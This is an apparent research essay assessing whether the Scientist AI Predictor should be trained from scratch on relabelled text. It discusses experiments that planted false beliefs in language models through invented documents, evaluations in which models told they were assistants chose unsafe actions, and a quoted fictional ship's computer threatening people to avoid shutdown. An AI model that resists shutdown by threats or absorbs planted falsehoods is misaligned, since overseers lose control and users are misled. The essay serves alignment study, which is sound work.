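Bengio and colleagues do not start their Predictor from a pretrained language model. They say their guarantees require the Predictor to learn from a large body of relabelled text, so that it understands what questions about truth mean. A pretrained model learned its language from ordinary text, where facts and claims look alike. Their explanation doesn't mention characters, though the 2025 plan did give imitation of humans as a reason to avoid pretrained models.

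The same remark suggests an experiment that does start from a pretrained model, fine-tuning it with the Scientist AI objective on relabelled text. The results could be evidence of the framework's advantages in safety and accuracy. The paper reports no such experiment and lists tests of the relabelling as future work.

### Relabelling three sentences

*Contextualization* rewrites training data to mark "someone claimed X" differently from "X is true". A record counts as a *factual observation* if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Almost everything else becomes a *communication act*, with its source, place of publication and date.

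| Original text | Relabelled record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A rain gauge's log: "4.2 mm" | Fact: the gauge at Station 12 measured 4.2 mm of rain on 3 May 2024 | Nothing about the reading |
| A brochure: "Our kettle is safe" | The kettle's maker stated in a brochure in March 2024 that the kettle is safe | Whether the kettle is safe |
| A ship's computer in a novel: "If you shut me down, I will open the airlock" | A novelist wrote, in a novel published in 2019, that a ship's computer said these words | Why the novelist wrote them |

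The kettle example adapts one from *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026), in which a company states that its product is safe. *Factual syntax* is the form of words reserved for facts. Users can also phrase questions in it, so they can ask whether "the kettle is safe" is true even though no record contains that statement in factual syntax.

The relabelled text still contains the threat word for word. A base model trained on the novel learns to produce the threat whenever the preceding text leads up to it. The Predictor learns to estimate how probable it is that a novelist would write it, and doing that well still requires representing how menacing computers talk in novels. The network therefore represents the ship's computer either way, but relabelling is meant to keep the computer's words attributed to a novelist.

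Sorting real text is harder than the table suggests, because a sentence can imply a claim without stating it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The models kept generating the claim that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer repeated the posts' inflated count. A relabelling program that marked only the number as a claim would have missed the claim about arrests, which was the more persistent falsehood.

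### How "X is true" helps to explain "A said X"

Because most text becomes communication acts, the Predictor has few examples of factual syntax to learn from. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained how training would make up for this. For every record that somebody wrote X, the model must include "X is true" as one possible cause. The truth of X is then a hidden variable that affects how likely the records are.

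Suppose the kettle has a 0.9 prior probability of being safe, and there are three records about it.

| Record | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Odds that the kettle is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 9 to 1 |
| The maker says it is safe | 0.98 | 0.95 | 9.3 to 1 |
| A laboratory reports overheating | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 1 |
| An owner reports a burnt plug | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.23 to 1 |

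The Predictor should end up with a probability of about 0.19 that the kettle is safe. The maker's statement hardly changes this probability, because the maker would say the same thing whether or not the kettle was safe. A text model continuing the brochure would still praise the kettle.

The hidden variable also lowers the training loss. A model that predicted the laboratory's report and the owner's complaint separately would give them probabilities of 0.125 and 0.23, or 0.029 for the pair. A model that knows both depend on the kettle gives the pair

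0.9 × 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.049,

which cuts the log loss from 3.55 to 3.02. The saving grows as more people write about the kettle, since one fact helps to predict all of them. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect training to favour explanations in terms of facts over imitation of each author.

However, "people believe the kettle is dangerous" would link many of the records nearly as well as a fact about the kettle would. If, inside the network, "the kettle is unsafe" came to mean that people believe it is, the Predictor would be back to reporting what people say. Measurements can separate the two meanings for kettles, but they are much scarcer for questions about someone's motives, where a simulated character would have the most room to influence the answers.

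Bengio and colleagues treat the dominance of facts as an assumption to test. They suggest using pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask for a fact or for what somebody would say, as well as paraphrases, translations and contradictions. In the talk, Bengio admitted that he could not completely rule out drift in the meaning of a hidden variable, and proposed comparing that meaning with the one the same words have in an ordinary language model.

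### Do labels stop a model from believing what it reads?

Ordinary training leads language models to state popular claims as if they were true. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared unsupported medical claims made by language models with the documents the models had learned from. In two models, such claims were more closely related to the share of relevant documents supporting them than to the number of those documents. Relabelling is meant to break the link between how popular a claim is and whether a model states it as true.

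A label alone has little effect in fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts one at a time, each with 40,000 invented documents and as many ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from a golfer's rejection of a contract to a law of gravity with the wrong exponent. In one version, every invented document began with a warning that somebody had written it to make a language model believe something false. The warning weakened the model's belief in the most absurd facts but made little or no difference to the plausible ones. The models easily detected the warning when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

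Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same in Qwen3-8B. After training on documents explicitly marked as fictional, the model identified their claims as fictional only about 9 per cent of the time. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres. The model resisted that claim in 22 per cent of its answers, whether or not the documents were marked.

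Penman then left out the notes and instead changed the training signal by adding a small network that edits the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights. Penman trained this editor using a teacher that had been told which claims were fictional, and rewarded edits that made the fine-tuned model answer questions as the teacher did. On documents the editor had never seen, the model called the claims fictional about 91 per cent of the time. A second editor taught the model to attribute the claims to a test by a named organisation, which is close to what a communication act does. Training an editor took roughly 190 GPU hours.

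I think the contrast between the notes and the editor is the most useful evidence here. Training on a labelled document rewards a model for predicting the document's words, not for judging whether they are true. Penman's editor learned from questions about whether claims were true. The hidden variables in the Scientist AI design would make the Predictor judge this for every recorded claim, so the failure of simple labels is weaker evidence against the design than it first appears. However, Penman's teacher already knew which claims were false. The Predictor would have to infer this from the other records, which is much harder and which none of these experiments tested.

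Some researchers are more hopeful about labels. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes devoting 5 to 10 per cent of fine-tuning text to false claims that are labelled as false and paired with corrections. The corrections may matter more than the labels, because they give the model a true claim to learn instead.

### When a character absorbs the falsehood

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that worked. They trained the model on conversations that opened with an instruction listing the false facts and telling it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the facts. Using the same approach in documents reduced belief in them but did not fully prevent it. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role and left its usual truthful character unchanged.

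Inoculation prompting relies on a similar idea. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for an unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. *Alignment Pretraining* counts the method among the best available defences against emergent misalignment. The same reasoning may explain GPT-4o's security-course result, which Nadaf couldn't reproduce in a smaller model.

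These results are a problem for anyone who wants an engine without characters, because the protection seems to come from the model's ability to play a character. A pretrained model can already attribute a falsehood to a character who is pretending, whereas a network with random weights has to learn the difference between saying something and believing it from the relabelled records while it learns everything else.

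Researchers also need to test belief with more than direct questions. When Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 unlabelled false documents, the models chose the planted answer at least 95.8 per cent of the time when asked directly. In a game that depended on the same facts, they made the planted choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. The gap was sometimes reversed. A guardrail is seldom asked about the planted claim itself. It has to estimate a harm several steps away, so researchers would need to test those estimates separately.

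### Text about AI and the assistant character

Relabelling is also meant to stop a model from learning its behaviour from stories about AIs. LawZero cites an Anthropic finding that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes a model more likely to reproduce it. *Alignment Pretraining* tested a related effect by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text each. One model learned from ordinary text. A second learned from text in which about 9 per cent of the documents had been replaced to remove most discussion of AI. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

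The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of situations. The table shows the percentage of unsafe choices each model made before any training as an assistant.

| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
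| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

Assistant training reduced the differences but did not remove them. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text made unsafe choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind, and a choice between two written options is a crude measure of behaviour. Still, a drop from 45 to 9 per cent is hard to explain by chance.

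This is strong evidence for the problem that relabelling addresses, but it doesn't test relabelling itself, because all four models learned from unlabelled text. A Predictor that had read the same stories should also expect an AI in a story to behave badly, since that prediction would be accurate. The test for relabelling is whether the stories affect the Predictor's answers to questions about anything else. If they lowered its estimates of harm from real AI systems, for instance, the records of what novelists wrote would have affected its beliefs about the world.

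Adding good examples also worked far better than removing bad ones, so a developer who only wants a better-behaved assistant character may have an easier option than relabelling everything. Adding good examples is less attractive for an inference engine, because a kind character can also distort probabilities.

### Recovering the characters from outside

Bengio and colleagues claim that relabelling loses none of a language model's predictive ability. In principle, one could recover ordinary next-token probabilities from an accurate Predictor by giving it the opening of a record, such as "If you shut me down, I will", and asking for the probability that the next token is "open", whatever follows. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary would give the same distribution that a text model would produce.

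A short program could then make the ship's computer talk by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and querying the Predictor again. To draw each token, the program could query the probability that it is in one half of the vocabulary, pick a half at random using that probability, and keep halving until one token is left. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes about 16 queries per token instead of 50,000, or about 320 for a threat of twenty tokens. The program stores the text, so the Predictor doesn't need memory.

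Bengio agrees that queries about what somebody would say give the same result as a language model. Code outside the model could even create an agent by repeatedly querying the model for what an agent would do to reach some goal, then doing it. Bengio answers that the danger comes from goals nobody chose, whereas people would have chosen this goal and could see it in the code.

An engine trained from scratch could therefore still simulate characters, but it would not do so by default. A base model answers every query with what somebody might write, and developers have to train it to do otherwise. The Predictor would answer a question about the kettle with a probability about the kettle, and would describe a character's words only when a query asked for them. Since the scaffold is ordinary code, an auditor could search it for such queries far more easily than they could search billions of weights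 for a character. This protects against accidents, but much less against an owner who wants to run a dangerous character.

Bengio and colleagues present the claim as an engineering requirement and have not verified it. If it is false, the Predictor has lost some knowledge of how people talk and would be worse at foreseeing a fraud or a threat. If it is true, the same weights hold every character that a text model has, and safety depends on the boundary between the two kinds of question. Starting from random weights avoids the extra initialization distortion that inherited characters could cause, but it can't guarantee that the boundary will hold for characters the network learns later.

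### The cost of starting again

Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips to train, which a well-funded research group can afford, but the models were far behind the frontier. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so a model with twenty times as many parameters, trained on twenty times as much text, would need about 400 times as much compute, or 8 million chip hours. Training a Predictor from scratch would take even more, because it also requires relabelling the whole dataset and evaluating hidden statements as well as records during training. If a language model does the relabelling, its mistakes and slant could enter the labels, although people can read the labels and correct them.

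Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026 and was seeking government money, partly for computing. It aimed first to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models, and might build a completely new model later. An organisation of that size can't easily match the largest laboratories' training runs, and a Predictor that understands less than the agent it monitors may fail to predict the harm that agent would cause.

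Relabelling only the last part of training would take less compute. *Alignment Pretraining* got most of the benefit from a final billion tokens, half of them about well-behaved AIs. After training as an assistant, the model trained this way made unsafe choices 15.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent for the model that had seen such documents throughout. At the rate of the full runs, a billion tokens would take less than 40 chip hours. But the model has already learned the characters by then, and late training may only change which of them it uses.

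For a guardrail that developers need soon, I would fine-tune an existing model and make sure that the training asks whether claims are true, because labels alone have done so badly. The case for starting again is stronger for a Predictor whose most important answers nobody can check. At present that case rests mainly on argument, and the experiment that Bengio and colleagues suggest would improve it most if it had three versions of one small model:

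| Version | Starting weights | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Random | Scientist AI objective on relabelled text |
| B | Pretrained on the same text without labels | Scientist AI objective on relabelled text |
| C | Pretrained on the same text without labels | Ordinary fine-tuning to answer questions with probabilities |

Comparing B with C would show what the objective and the relabelling achieve in a model that already has characters. Comparing A with B at equal loss would show the disadvantage of starting from a pretrained model. If a promoter's prompt or a novel's threat changed B's answers no more than A's, most of the reason for giving up existing models would disappear. At the size of the models in *Alignment Pretraining*, B and C could share one pretraining run, so the whole comparison might take little more compute than two or three full runs plus the relabelling.
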